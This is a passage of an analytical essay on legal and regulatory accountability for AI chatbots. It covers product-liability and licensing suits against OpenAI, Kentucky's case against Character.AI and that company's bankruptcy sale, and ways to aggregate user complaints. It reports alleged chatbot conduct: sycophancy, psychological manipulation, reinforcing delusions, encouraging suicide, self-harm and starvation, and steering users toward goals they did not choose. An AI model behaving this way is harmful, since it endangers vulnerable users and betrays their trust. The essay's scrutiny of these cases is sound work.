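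Incident databases are much weaker. *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026), an entry in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has an AI-generated summary and a label based on a news article about the lawsuit. Such entries help researchers find cases, but the news will rarely cover problems like a month of one-sided reflections about drinking.

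### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Plaintiffs suing over chatbots mostly rely on product liability and ordinary negligence instead of malpractice, since software has no professional standard of care. In a product liability claim, they may argue that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn people. They still have to prove causation and injury.

Several suits also draw on licensing law. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a 2026 suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a similar claim by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off her anti-seizure medication. These claims remain unproved.

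Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a complaint that combines an accusation that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license by recommending drug doses with claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The complaint also uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction or their money back under that law, but not damages.

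The licensing argument concerns who may give advice, so it would apply equally to a chatbot that offered a treatment plan once and to one that pressed it on a user for months. Other suits deal more closely with directive influence. Fortune (2025) reports seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks, alleges in an *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and that it drew him into delusions.

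Reinforcing a user's false belief is steering, even if the user had the idea first. The complaint is therefore about how the chatbot influenced Brooks, regardless of any credentials it claimed. But Brooks also alleges severe financial, reputational and emotional harm, whereas a user who only gave up an evening drink would have little harm to show a court.

People other than users can be harmed too. In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI over a former partner who had stalked her. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* (2026) reports her allegation that the company failed to act on several warnings that he was dangerous. If she is right, in-app reporting failed even when someone used it. OpenAI says it has continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through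 ChatGPT*.

Saved conversations give these plaintiffs an advantage over most counseling clients, who have no transcript. But users may have deleted theirs, and a transcript doesn't include the system's instructions or the company's reasons for releasing that version. Plaintiffs usually need a court's help to get that information.

A settlement can end a case before a court decides what the company should have done. In the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, the judge let most of the claims against Character.AI proceed (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Character.AI and Google settled with his mother in January 2026, so no jury ruled on the chatbot's conduct.

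### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

State attorneys general can sue even if no injured client has hired a lawyer. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Kentucky's attorney general had sued Character.AI in January over child safety, in a case separate from Pennsylvania's suit over false medical credentials.

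Kentucky alleges that the company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing and that its product encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation and "psychological manipulation". On October 7, the state filed a version without the earlier redactions. Horwitz reports that in the filing's worst examples, chatbots encouraged users to starve or cut themselves. The filing quotes transcripts but does not give every user's age, and it is unclear how the conversations came about.

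In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried the service after the allegations emerged and could not reproduce the behavior. By then, the company had restricted open-ended chats for minors and added crisis tools. Investigators need the old logs because testing the current product can't establish how last year's version behaved.

Character Technologies entered bankruptcy five days after Kentucky's new filing. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company but generally lets states continue to enforce their consumer protection laws. Kentucky would still have to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy, alongside other creditors.

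In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposes to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. Forty attorneys general responded with a filing about users' private conversations and children's safety. They worry that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract for bidders left out all nine conditions the states wanted.

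On December 2, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform with a bid worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, and the deal covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A Delaware court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8 (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026)). The court could still attach conditions.

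A disciplined counselor who moves to another state keeps their disciplinary record. Character.AI's models and users, however, may pass to a new owner while the legal claims stay with the old company. An order about steering would last only if it also bound whoever operates the system next.

### Combining complaints

The complaint "it kept bringing up quitting" is weak when one user makes it, but much stronger when two hundred users make it about the same version. The seven lawsuits of November 2025 are a little like this, since the plaintiffs all blame the design of GPT-4o.

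Complaints about human counselors are harder to combine because each counselor has only a few dozen clients at a time. Still, Browne and colleagues found some evidence that a small number of professionals may account for most complaints. Boards should therefore compare new complaints with old ones, including those they dismissed.

Suppose users file an average of four complaints a week about an AI coach pushing a goal they don't want, and 12 in the week after an update. If complaints arrive independently at a steady rate, chance would produce 12 or more in only about one week in 1,100. A regulator could then demand the logs from before and after the update and compare how each version treated users with the same stated goal.

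The regulator would have to count complaints carefully. Ohio's experience suggests that an easier form can increase complaints even if conduct has not changed. In the Dutch study, ten repeat complainants filed 29% of all complaints, and tribunals upheld only 10% of those. Counting complainants instead of complaints would prevent a few determined users from creating a false pattern.

Companies already hold the reports that users make in their apps, but outsiders can't see them. A law could require companies to send each report to a regulator, along with the model version, the user's recorded goal and, if the user agrees, the conversation. Terms of service can also hinder lawsuits by requiring private arbitration and barring users from suing as a group.

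Even a perfect system for combining complaints would miss problems that users hadn't noticed. A regulator could find some of these by asking everyone who complains, even about a billing error, what they wanted from the coach at the start and what it encouraged them to do. It could also ask the same questions of a random sample of users who have never complained, much as boards audit continuing education without waiting for a client to ask.
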